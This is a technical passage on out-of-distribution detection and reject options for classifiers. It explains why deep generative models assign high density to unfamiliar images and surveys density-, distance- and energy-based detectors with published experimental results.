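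El-Yaniv and Nisenson also give conditions under which the low-density rule is the best deterministic one in the worst case. The main condition is that whenever the opponent has an attack that favours one input over a rarer one, another available attack favours the rarer input by at least as much and leaves the probabilities of all other inputs unchanged. The opponent must also be able to swap two equally common inputs. Both conditions hold for an opponent who can use any distribution, but that opponent beats every deterministic rule by finding one accepted input and sending only that. The low-density rule is then optimal only in the sense that every deterministic rule catches nothing.

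Refusing at random helps because the opponent can't predict which attempts will fail. If the system refuses every input with probability δ, it catches only a fraction δ of attacks, whatever the opponent does. It can catch a much larger fraction when the opponent cannot imitate normal inputs perfectly. Suppose one input makes up 90% of normal traffic, ten rare ones make up 1% each, and the opponent has to use rare inputs in at least half of all attacks. If the false alarm rate is limited to 5%, a deterministic rule can refuse five of the rare inputs, so the opponent uses the other five and is never caught. If the system instead refuses each rare input half of the time, it catches at least a quarter of the attacks with the same false alarm rate.

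El-Yaniv and Nisenson solve the general problem for an opponent whose distribution must differ from that of normal inputs by at least a given amount. They find the best random rule by solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. In simulations with 50 possible inputs and δ = 5%, this rule missed considerably fewer attacks than the best deterministic rule over a wide range of required differences. Both rules did badly when the opponent could stay close to the distribution of normal inputs.

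If a classifier refuses inputs at random, an opponent who can try again may get through with the same input. Random refusal therefore keeps its advantage only if a refusal has some consequence, such as locking the account.

### Guarding against the worst errors

Another approach is to work out how badly the classifier could do in use, given only that it did well on average in training. This requires no assumption about which unfamiliar inputs the classifier will get wrong. It does require two densities: p_train(x), the input density called p(x) in earlier sections, and p_test(x), the density of the inputs expected in use.

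Let c(x) be the unknown loss from relying on the classifier's answer at x, scaled so that its average over the training distribution is at most 1. Let k be the loss from a refusal, on the same scale, and let a(x) be the probability that the system answers at x.

1. The designer sets a limit d on the expected cost of the answers given in use. This limit must hold for every cost function whose training average is at most 1.
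2. In the worst case, all the cost falls where the system answers often in use but had few training inputs. The expected cost can therefore be as large as the highest value of a(x) · p_test(x)/p_train(x).
3. To stay within the limit, a(x) can be at most d · p_train(x)/p_test(x) at every point.
4. Refusals cost something too, so the system should answer as often as this allows.

The result is

a(x) = min{1, d · p_train(x)/p_test(x)}.

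The worst possible total is then d plus k times the share of inputs refused, and the designer chooses the d that makes this smallest.

Suppose one kind of input makes up 99% of the training data but half of the inputs in use, and a second kind makes up the rest of both. If k = 10, the best d is about 0.51, and the system answers every input of the first kind and 1% of the second. If k = 1,000, the best d is 50, and the system answers everything, because even the worst errors consistent with training would do less harm than refusing.

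Unlike a density threshold, this rule does not withhold an answer just because an input is rare. An extreme reading that is equally rare in training and in use has a ratio near 1, so the system answers it as readily as any other when d is at least 1. The system becomes less likely to answer only when some kind of input appears more often in use than in training. If the inputs in use are a mixture of normal and novel ones, the ratio p_train(x)/p_test(x) equals P(known|x)/(1 − π0). The rule therefore relies on the same probability as the unknown-class rule, but it reduces the chance of an answer gradually instead of refusing every input past a cutoff.

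The approach has several weaknesses:

- It needs an accurate forecast of p_test, which is as hard to obtain as p0.
- As with the convex hull, a timestamp leads the system to refuse almost everything.
- Wherever p_train is above zero, the system still answers some of the time, however unfamiliar the input. The worst-case argument permits this, but a designer may not want a machine to act on such an answer even once in a hundred times.
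- The derivation adds up the costs of separate answers. It does not cover errors that make each other worse or answers that influence which inputs arrive next.

The rule extends to a series of inputs if each input's expected number of appearances replaces p_test. The system can then answer an unfamiliar input more readily if it is expected to appear once than if it is expected to recur.

### What follows a refusal

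The refusal cost r depends on what happens to the refused input. Often a person has to review it. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) presents this as an advantage, since a classifier that handles the easy medical cases leaves people more time for the difficult ones. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024), on recognising emergency vehicles on the road, points out that the review delays any action. A minute's delay may not matter for a medical scan, but a car approaching an ambulance has to do something while it waits, and r must include the cost of that fallback action.

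In the two-Gaussian example with 1% novel inputs, the refusal cost has very different effects on the two kinds of refusal:

| Refusal cost r | Refused as ambiguous | Refused as novel | Normal inputs refused | Novel inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Within ±2.37 | Beyond ±3.40 | 92% | 98% |
| 0.1 | Within ±1.10 | Beyond ±4.28 | 52% | 94% |
| 0.41 | Within ±0.18 | Beyond ±4.80 | 9% | 91% |
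| 0.5 | Practically none | Beyond ±4.90 | Practically none | 90% |

If refusals are very cheap, with r below about 0.006, the two refused regions meet and the system classifies nothing.

Reviewers also have limited time. With 10,000 inputs a day and r = 0.1, the system sends them about 5,300, of which 94 are novel. If they can handle only 1,000, the designer can raise r to 0.41, which reduces the number to about 970. The reviewers still see 91 of the 100 novel inputs, because almost all the inputs they no longer receive are ambiguous ones.

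Reviewers also make mistakes. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) discusses systems that hand cases to experts. In these systems, the penalty r for handing over a case can be the expert's own classification error, so r varies from input to input. Suppose the time spent on a review counts as 0.05 of an error. If the reviewer can examine the object itself and errs 5% of the time, r is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. If the reviewer sees only the same reading as the classifier, x = 0, where the two classes are equally likely, the reviewer errs half the time and r is 0.55. Guessing has an expected penalty of 0.5, so the system should answer.

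Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) make this distinction precise in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* by splitting a classifier's expected error into the error even the best possible classifier would make and the avoidable remainder, called regret. At x = 0, a classifier with the correct class probabilities has an expected error of one half and no regret. A system that refuses in order to avoid mistakes should threshold the total expected error, while one that refuses in order to consult a better classifier should threshold the regret. Detecting novel inputs requires a third score, the density ratio. When they compared 14 methods on data that many people had labelled, some methods ranked near the top for one purpose and near the bottom for another. They conclude that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty score is meant to support.

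Reviewing a refused input can also produce a label that improves the classifier. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) connects refusal with active learning, in which a system requests the labels that would help it most, and with methods that add new classes over time. The first labelled example of a new fault may let the classifier recognise the next one, whereas another label at x = 0 adds little if the classifier already models the classes as evenly matched there. The designer can subtract this benefit from ε₃, the cost of refusing a novel input in the rule by Franc and colleagues, which moves the outer boundary inwards.

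Smyth planned for the antenna's monitoring system to warn operators immediately when it refused to classify an unfamiliar reading, and to record the reading so that engineers could compare it with other events at the station and look for the cause. The long-term aim was an algorithm that would sort the recorded readings into distinct kinds of fault and add each kind to the system as a new class. Smyth warned that with continuous measurements this might be impossible without strong assumptions about how the data arise.

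## Why deep generative models give high density to unfamiliar images

The antenna system estimated the density of two measurements. A 32 × 32 colour photograph has 3,072 measurements, three for each pixel, which is far too many for a precise kernel estimate. In the late 2010s, neural networks that generate images seemed to solve this problem, because many of them also compute a density. With an accurate density for photographs, an image classifier could have used Bishop's procedure unchanged.

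### How a neural network computes the density of an image

An *autoregressive model*, such as PixelCNN, takes the pixels in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The log-density of the image is the sum of the logs of these predictions:

log p(x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A *normalizing flow*, such as RealNVP or Glow, is an invertible network f that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, its code. Training pushes the codes of the training images towards a standard Gaussian. The rule for changing coordinates then gives

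log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_Z is the Gaussian density and the last term is the log of the factor by which f expands volume near x. A *variational autoencoder* treats each image as the product of a short list of hidden numbers. Its exact density is an integral over all their possible values, so in practice it gives only a lower bound.

Training any of these models raises the log-density of the training images, or the bound on it. A density must integrate to one, so raising it in one place lowers it elsewhere, and one would expect unfamiliar images to have lower density. Researchers usually report log-density in *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of measurements, so a lower figure means a higher density.

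### Photographs and house numbers

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Bishop's proposal. They trained a small version of Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed densities for unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and for SVHN, which contains street photographs of house numbers. They repeated the test by training on Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey pictures of clothing, and using the handwritten digits of MNIST as the unfamiliar images.

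| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 1.83 |

In both cases the unfamiliar images had the higher density. The gap between photographs and house numbers is about 1.07 bits per dimension, or 3,300 bits per image, which makes a typical house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as dense as a typical photograph. The whole distribution of densities was shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. The same thing happened with PixelCNN, a variational autoencoder, and Glow trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet photographs. Averaging five separately trained models did not help, and the gap was there throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Images of a single colour had the highest densities. But a model trained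 on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term in the flow's formula, which was much larger for house numbers. They then built a flow whose volume term is the same for every image, and the result persisted. For this flow they could approximate the gap:

average log p (novel) − average log p (normal) ≈ ½ · Σ curvature · (novel variance − normal variance),

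where the curvature is the second derivative of the log-density, which is negative here. The two collections have roughly the same average image, but the house numbers vary less around it. Summed over the pixels, their variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Both factors are negative, so the formula predicts a higher density for house numbers whatever the network's weights. Fading images towards grey, which shrinks their variance, raised their density, as the formula implies.

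The approximation is crude and covers only one kind of flow, but it describes the same situation as the earlier example of a narrow Gaussian inside a wide one.

### The typical set

With thousands of measurements, the highest density can lie where inputs practically never fall. For 1,000 independent standard Gaussian measurements, the log-density is a constant minus ½‖x‖², so it is highest at the centre. But ‖x‖² averages 1,000, so a random draw lies about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the centre, and its log-density is about 500 lower than the centre's. The density at the centre is therefore about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a typical draw.

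Draws rarely land near the centre because there is so little volume there. The volume of a thin shell at distance r is proportional to r⁹⁹⁹, and up to a distance of about 31.6 this volume grows faster than the density falls. About 95% of draws lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the centre, and the probability that a draw lands within 15.8 of it is about 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

The *typical set* contains the inputs whose log-density is close to its average:

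|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε, where H is the average of −log p(x) over normal inputs, called the *entropy*.

For the Gaussian this is a thin shell around radius 31.6. The level set for α = 5% is the whole ball of radius 32.8, including the centre. It is the smallest region that holds 95% of the probability, but removing everything within 30.2 of the centre would reduce its volume by less than one part in 10³⁵. Accepting the interior therefore causes very few errors if novel inputs are spread evenly, but many if they are concentrated there. Novel inputs with half the standard deviation lie about 15.8 from the centre, and their log-density is on average 375 higher than that of normal inputs. A density threshold accepts them all, even though p(x) is known exactly.

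Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that house numbers are in the same position. In support, they noted that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything resembling a house number, and that an all-black image had the highest density of any they tried under a Fashion-MNIST model that never generates one. They therefore proposed refusing a batch of M images when

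|(1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H| > ε.

The test estimates H from the training images and sets ε using random batches of held-out normal images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it refused 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

However, a classifier usually has to judge one image at a time. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson objected in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) that inputs seldom arrive in batches that are entirely normal or entirely novel. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues tried the single-image version in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019). It raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.845 for house numbers but lowered it from 0.621 to 0.458 for celebrity faces.

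The test also fails when novel inputs have ordinary densities. In the Gaussian example, an input with 31.6 in one measurement and zero in the other 999 has the same density as a typical draw, whose largest measurement is usually only about 3.4. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs densities that overlapped almost completely with those for faces, so no ε could refuse the photographs and keep the faces. The average for the photographs was even closer to H than the average for unseen faces.

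### Background pixels

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked at which pixels the density comes from. An autoregressive model's log-density is a sum with one term per pixel, so it can be split into a background part and an object part. On Fashion-MNIST, the background accounted for most of the log-density. The share of black pixels in an image correlated with its log-density at 0.85, and handwritten digits have a lot of black around them.

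Ren et al. (2019) found a milder version of the problem in DNA. They trained a network on sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then used its log-density to detect sequences from classes discovered after 2016. The log-density depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, which varies between bacteria but is a poor guide to whether a class is known. The AUROC was 0.626, where 0.5 is chance.

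Their remedy is to train a second model on corrupted copies of the training data, with perhaps 10% to 20% of the pixels or letters replaced at random. The corruption destroys the shapes of objects but leaves the general statistics of the background. The score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the density under the second model. If both models describe backgrounds equally well, those terms cancel. With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers rose from 0.095 to 0.930, and for clothing against digits from 0.089 to 0.994. For the bacteria it reached only 0.755.

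This score is the logarithm of the density ratio p(x)/p₀(x) from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with corrupted images standing in for novel ones. Zhang and Wischik therefore regard the ratio as a principled method and not just a correction for a faulty density. As before, p₀ is difficult to choose. Ren and colleagues tuned the corruption on other novel images, such as CIFAR-10 photographs converted to greyscale for the house-number test, so the method used some information about what novel images look like.

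### Image complexity

Images with black backgrounds are simple, and Serrà and colleagues argued that simplicity in general raises the density. They measured an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-density across 12 collections was between −0.90 and −0.96. They also averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, and the density rose at each step.

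For house numbers, compressed size alone gives nearly the same ranking as the density, with an AUROC of 0.077 for compressed size and 0.083 for density. But complexity does not fully explain the densities. Traffic sign images usually compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs, yet Glow tended to give them a lower density. Glow had evidently learned something specific to its training images, but differences in complexity were hiding it.

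To bring it out, Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x).

S is high when the model needs many bits to encode an image that a general-purpose compressor encodes in few. This too is a density ratio, because a compressor implicitly assigns each image a probability of 2 to the power of minus its compressed length. With Glow, S raised the AUROC to 0.950 for house numbers, 0.931 for traffic signs and 0.863 for faces.

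The score did worst on images most like the training set. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN++. Even the Glow result overstates the method's performance, because Serrà and colleagues compared novel images with the model's own training images. In the same comparison, unseen CIFAR-10 photographs had an AUROC of 0.618, when the ideal was 0.5.

The choice of compressor also matters. When Glow was trained on images of clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than chance.

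### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the same pattern with a standard identity. If novel inputs follow a distribution Q, their average log-density under the model is

average log p = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q).

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model fits the novel inputs and is never negative. H(Q) is the entropy of the novel inputs. Images that vary little have low entropy, which can raise their average density by more than the poor fit lowers it.

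In the Gaussian example, the novel inputs have 1,000 measurements, each with half the standard deviation of the normal inputs. Their entropy is 693 lower than that of the normal inputs, which raises their log-density, and their misfit is 318, which lowers it. Their log-density is therefore 375 higher.

This calculation can be done roughly for the house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained Glow on house numbers, and it needed 2.06 bits per dimension for unseen ones. The entropy can't be much higher than that. The CIFAR-10 model needed 2.39, so its misfit is at least about 0.33 bits per dimension, or 1,000 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits house numbers badly. It still gives them higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs because the photographs need about 1.4 bits per dimension more than house numbers even when each collection has its own model.

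The identity also explains why likelihood ratios help. Subtracting the average log-density under a reference model p₀ from the one under p cancels H(Q) and leaves KL(Q‖p₀) − KL(Q‖p). The typicality test corrects only for the entropy of the normal inputs, so a novel collection with a different entropy and a different misfit can still have an ordinary average log-density.

However, this account works best when some images could belong to both the normal and the novel collections. If none could, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density, and the misfit would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that in that case the model's errors must be part of the explanation.

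### What normalizing flows learn

Kirichenko and colleagues traced the problem to the way flows process pixels. Each *coupling layer* in a flow such as RealNVP leaves some pixels a unchanged and uses them to transform the others, b:

b → (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a)),

where neural networks compute t and s. The log-density includes the sum of all the s values, so training favours large ones. But a large s stretches whatever remains of b after the shift, which pushes the code away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers the density there. The layer can afford a large s only if −t(a) is an accurate prediction of b. High density thus goes to images whose hidden pixels are easy to predict from the visible ones.

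In most images a pixel resembles its neighbours, so a network can learn to predict pixels from their neighbours in pictures of clothes and apply the same method to digits. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the layers' outputs and found accurate predictions for both, with s largest in areas of a single colour. They also made the flow predict one half of an image from the other, so that it could not rely on neighbouring pixels. In that case, an early layer stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and a later layer used that information to predict the top half.

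They also proved that the training objective leaves the density of unfamiliar images almost entirely open:

1. Take any bounded density p, a finite set of training images and a finite set of novel ones.
2. Draw balls around the training images so small that together they hold at most half of the probability, and leave the density inside them alone.
3. Move all the remaining probability into tiny balls around the novel images.
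4. Shrinking those balls makes the density at the novel images as high as one likes, while the density at every training image stays the same.

Training therefore can't distinguish the new density from the old one, and the network's design determines which of the two the learned density resembles. Flows can separate the collections. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by explicitly training one to lower the density of house numbers. They also added a narrow bottleneck to the networks that compute s and t, which makes it harder to copy neighbouring pixels. This reversed the order of clothing and digits, but house numbers still had slightly higher density than celebrity faces.

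Kirichenko and colleagues tested only flows with coupling layers and left other models to later work. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders have no coupling layers, yet they also give high density to unfamiliar images. A similar explanation is plausible for PixelCNN because it also predicts pixels from other pixels.

### Estimation error

If the explanations based on typicality and entropy are right, even a perfect density estimate would fail to detect unfamiliar images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) disagree in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* and attribute the failure to errors in the estimated density. They question the typical-set argument's premise that house numbers lie where the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs is high. That premise does seem doubtful, since someone collecting pictures of dogs and trucks would hardly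 ever include a close-up of a house number.

A model of the wrong form can easily make such an error. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting Gaussian has its peak at zero, a value highly atypical of the data. The single Gaussian fitted earlier to two separate classes had the same fault.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method is guaranteed to beat chance without an assumption about which novel distributions matter. So although they blame the estimate, even a perfect one could miss some kinds of novelty. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a perfect density still depends on the choice of coordinates.

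An experiment in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) counts against a simple version of this view. A flow trained on images of clothing assigned lower density to images it had generated itself than to handwritten digits, even though the model fits its own output perfectly. Making the model's samples more like the training data would not remove this gap.

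I think a model can give digits a high density and still almost never generate them. Suppose a model trained on images of clothing wrongly assigns a millionth of its probability to digits. Its average log-density on clothing falls by only about a millionth, so training does little to correct the mistake, and the model generates about one digit per million images. The density at the digits can still be enormous if that probability is concentrated in a small enough volume.

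### Images with few ways to vary

Kamkari and colleagues explain how the volume can be so small. Images fill only a thin part of the space of all pixel values, because most changes to a real image make it implausible. An image's *local intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions in which it can vary and remain plausible. Simple images have fewer such directions, so the region around them is thin in more directions.

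They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The normal inputs form a flat disc, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The model also puts a share δ of its probability in a distant needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The ratio of the peak densities is

needle / disc = δσ / ((1 − δ)ε).

With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the needle is 1,000 times as dense as the disc, although only one draw in a million comes from it. The example also shows why the failure occurs when the novel inputs form the thinner region. If they formed the thicker one, a high density there would add up to a large probability, and they would show up in the model's samples.

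The matching test uses two thresholds. It accepts an image only if

log p(x) ≥ log λ and D(x) ≥ D₀,

where D(x) is an estimate of the local dimension. For a flow, D(x) counts the directions in which a small change to the code noticeably changes the image, which means the singular values of the matrix ∂x/∂z above some cutoff. Kamkari and colleagues set this cutoff using only the training images. They then compared several repairs on one and the same flow for each training set:

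| Score | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against faces | House numbers against CIFAR-10 | House numbers against faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Ratio to a model of corrupted images | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Density and local dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

The first collection in each heading is the normal one. In the last two columns, the novel images are more complex than the normal ones, and density alone detects them almost perfectly. Both ratio methods do much worse, which suggests that their designers fitted them to the well-known failures. The ratio to corrupted images also does far worse on house numbers here than it did in the experiments of Ren and colleagues, who used PixelCNN++ and tuned the corruption.

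The local dimension test is the only repair in the table that never does worse than density alone, but the comparison favours it somewhat because its AUROC uses the best pair of thresholds at each false alarm rate. Finding that pair requires novel images that a designer would not have. Even with this advantage, its AUROC is only 0.655 for faces against CIFAR-10, which is too low for a dependable detector.

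### Which explanations fit together

Black backgrounds, small compressed files, low entropy and low local dimension are overlapping measures of how simple an image is. Kirichenko and colleagues explain how a flow gives simple images high density, and the geometric account explains why the model can give them high density without ever generating them. These accounts support each other, and Kamkari and colleagues describe theirs as complementary to the work on flows.

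Researchers still disagree about whether a perfect model would fail in the same way. If CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers never overlap, as Kamkari et al. and Zhang et al. believe, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density, so the observed failure must involve some estimation error. If they do overlap, typicality and entropy could cause the failure without any estimation error. No experiment has settled this, because nobody knows the true density of photographs. The Gaussian example proves that failure without estimation error is possible, but not that it happened with house numbers.

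The reason for these high densities matters less to someone building a detector than it might seem. Training does not control the density a model gives to unfamiliar images, and even with an exact density, a threshold would catch only the novel inputs that lie away from the density's peaks.

### Diffusion models and work since 2025

*Diffusion models*, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce far more convincing pictures than Glow did. They can also compute a density, because the denoising process is equivalent to a flow that changes the image continuously. However, they have not been better at detecting unfamiliar images. In the experiments of Kamkari and colleagues, the density from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.064 against house numbers, almost the same as the flow's 0.063. Adding local dimension raised it to 0.944, but the AUROC against faces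 was still only 0.648. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also finds that a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent design, can fail catastrophically, and that the quality of a generative model is not strongly associated with how well it detects novel images.

Papers from 2026 still start from this failure and supplement the density with something else. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) perturbs each image before the flow scores it, perturbing it more if it looks less like a stored set of normal images. This raises the entropy of unfamiliar images and so lowers their density. On standard benchmarks, they then get lower densities than familiar images, as expected. But the method still works when the flow receives meaningless noise instead of the image. In that case, the information about novelty must come from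 the comparison with stored images, and the flow only converts it into a density.

A continuous flow assigns each image a code, whose Gaussian density depends only on its distance from the centre. Rearranging the code's numbers therefore does not change the density, even if the new order forms an obvious pattern. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the outlines of digits in the codes of a flow trained on clothing. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) later test whether an image's code looks like random noise, and refuse the image if it does not. The test works on single images, needs no novel examples and strictly controls the false alarm rate. They find none of the usual bias towards simple images. The test would also catch the earlier Gaussian input with 31.6 in one place and zeros elsewhere, if it examines how the individual values are distributed.

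Like the typicality test, the method in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) needs a batch of inputs from the same source. It uses a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that computes a density. The method keeps the values from every node, which preserves differences that the final density would hide.

Kirichenko and colleagues kept the same kind of density model but changed its input. They passed each image through a network already trained to recognise ImageNet objects and fitted a flow to the 1,792 features it computed. Flows fitted to the features of faces or house numbers detected the other collections almost perfectly. The flow fitted to CIFAR-10 features correctly gave house numbers a lower average density than photographs, but the two distributions overlapped and the AUROC was only 0.73. High dimension alone can't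 have caused the original failure, since there are more than half as many features as pixel values. Flows also gave higher density to normal inputs in tables of measurements, where each column already describes something meaningful.

Fitting the density of the features more closely does not necessarily improve novelty detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a Gaussian mixture fitted to a network's features, with one component per class. As the researchers replaced the estimated covariances step by step with the identity matrix, the mixture fit the normal data worse but detected novel images better at every step.

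## Density thresholds on the features of a trained network

The features that Kirichenko and colleagues passed to their flow are ones a network already computes when it classifies an image. A typical image network reduces the 150,528 pixel values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph to about 2,000 features in its second-to-last layer. It then computes a *logit* for each class, a weighted sum of these features, and the softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities.

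Many detectors for images now apply a density threshold to these features instead of the pixels. Training discards much of the background detail that dominated the density of raw images, and it tends to gather each class into a compact cluster that a simple density model can fit. A designer can also add such a detector to a finished network without retraining it. But a designer who uses features changes the coordinates in which density is measured, and so makes an assumption about where novel inputs fall. The change is also irreversible, because many different images can have the same features.

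### One Gaussian per class

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the method that most later work builds on. In its basic form it has five steps:

1. Run every training input through the network and record its features z.
2. Compute the mean μ_c of the features for each class c.
3. Compute a single covariance matrix Σ from the deviations of all training features from their own class means.
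4. For a new input, compute the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to each class mean, d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).
5. Refuse the input if the smallest of these distances is above a threshold chosen on a calibration set.

The distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations, as in Hotelling's chart. Each class's Gaussian density is a constant times e^(−d_c/2). When the classes share a covariance, the constant is the same for all of them, so refusing inputs that are far from every class means refusing inputs whose highest class density is low.

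Sharing the covariance matrix across classes is partly necessary. ImageNet has roughly 1,000 training images per class. Their deviations from the class mean span at most 999 directions, so a separate covariance matrix of 2,048 features for each class would have no inverse.

With fewer features or more data, each class can have its own covariance, and the detector can threshold the summed density

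q(z) = Σ π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c),

where π_c is the share of training inputs in class c.

For example, suppose a network computes two features and has two equally common classes, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). In both classes the features are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The squared distance of a normal input from its own class mean exceeds t with probability e^(−t/2), so a threshold of about 5.99 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. The matching threshold on the summed density is about 0.0020.

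| Features | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Summed density | Largest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 2.25 | 0.0129 | Practically 1 |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 9 | 0.00088 | 0.5 |
| (6, 0) | 3 | 9 | 0.00044 | Practically 1 |

All three inputs are the same Euclidean distance from their nearest class mean. The detector accepts only (3, 3), because the classes vary more vertically than horizontally. The smallest Mahalanobis distance is the same at (0, 0) and (6, 0), but the summed density is twice as high at (0, 0) because both classes contribute there.

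The two scores differ more when the classes have different covariances. If one class is spread twice as widely as another in both directions, its density at the same Mahalanobis distance is a quarter as high, so a density threshold refuses more of its inputs.

### Distance to the nearest training inputs

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested whether the features of each class were Gaussian and found that they were not. Their detector does not assume a Gaussian distribution. It divides every feature vector by its length, measures the distance r_k from a new input's vector to the k-th nearest training vector, and refuses the input if r_k is too large.

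This distance stands in for a density because a ball of radius r_k around the new input contains k of the n training inputs. If the features have m dimensions and c_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1, the density is roughly

p̂(z) = k / (n · c_m · r_kᵐ).

With 1,000 training inputs, two features and k = 10, a radius r_k of 0.5 gives a density of 0.0127, and doubling the radius divides the density by four. A larger radius always gives a lower density estimate, so scoring by radius or by density gives the same regions. The density estimate is of little use in many dimensions. If 2,048 normalised features varied in all 2,047 directions available to them, a 1% increase in r_k would divide the density by about 700 million.

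On CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 5%, the nearest-neighbour score missed 29% of novel images on average and the Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score missed 55% and the Mahalanobis distance 87%. Training the network to pull images of the same class together reduced the nearest-neighbour figures to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet. Older methods did much worse on the CIFAR-10 features from this training. The local outlier factor missed 40%, the one-class support vector machine 52% and the isolation forest 65%.

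Dividing each feature vector by its length lowered the missed novelty rate on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. Before this division, normal images had longer feature vectors than novel ones in this network, which put normal images further from each other.

Sun and colleagues also prove that their rule matches the best possible one, given their density estimate. The proof again assumes a uniform background, but here novel inputs are spread evenly over only the part of feature space where normal inputs are rare. It therefore also assumes that no novel input has familiar features.

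### The energy score

The energy score needs only the logits f_c(x). Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_c(x))

and refuse inputs whose energy is too high. To see the link with density, read exp(f_c(x)) as proportional to the joint density of the input x and the class c. Dividing by the sum over classes gives the softmax probabilities, as Bayes' theorem requires. The sum itself is then proportional to p(x), and −E(x) equals log p(x) plus a constant.

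One network gave almost the same largest class probability to a CIFAR-10 photograph (1.0) and a house number (0.99), but −E was 11.19 for the photograph and 7.11 for the house number. Across six collections of novel images, using the energy instead of the class probability lowered the average missed novelty rate from 51% to 33%. However, the energy had a slightly lower AUROC than the class probability for house numbers and textures.

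A classifier's logits need not be log-densities, though. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) points out that adding the same number to all the logits of an input leaves the class probabilities unchanged but changes the implied log p(x). For example, an input with logits 10 and 2 and an input with logits 5 and −3 both get a probability of 0.9997 for the first class, but their energies differ by 5, which would make the density at the first input about 148 times the density at the second. That difference has no effect on the training error.

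Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of normal inputs by raising the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum. This explains why the score often works, but it does not make the energy a density.

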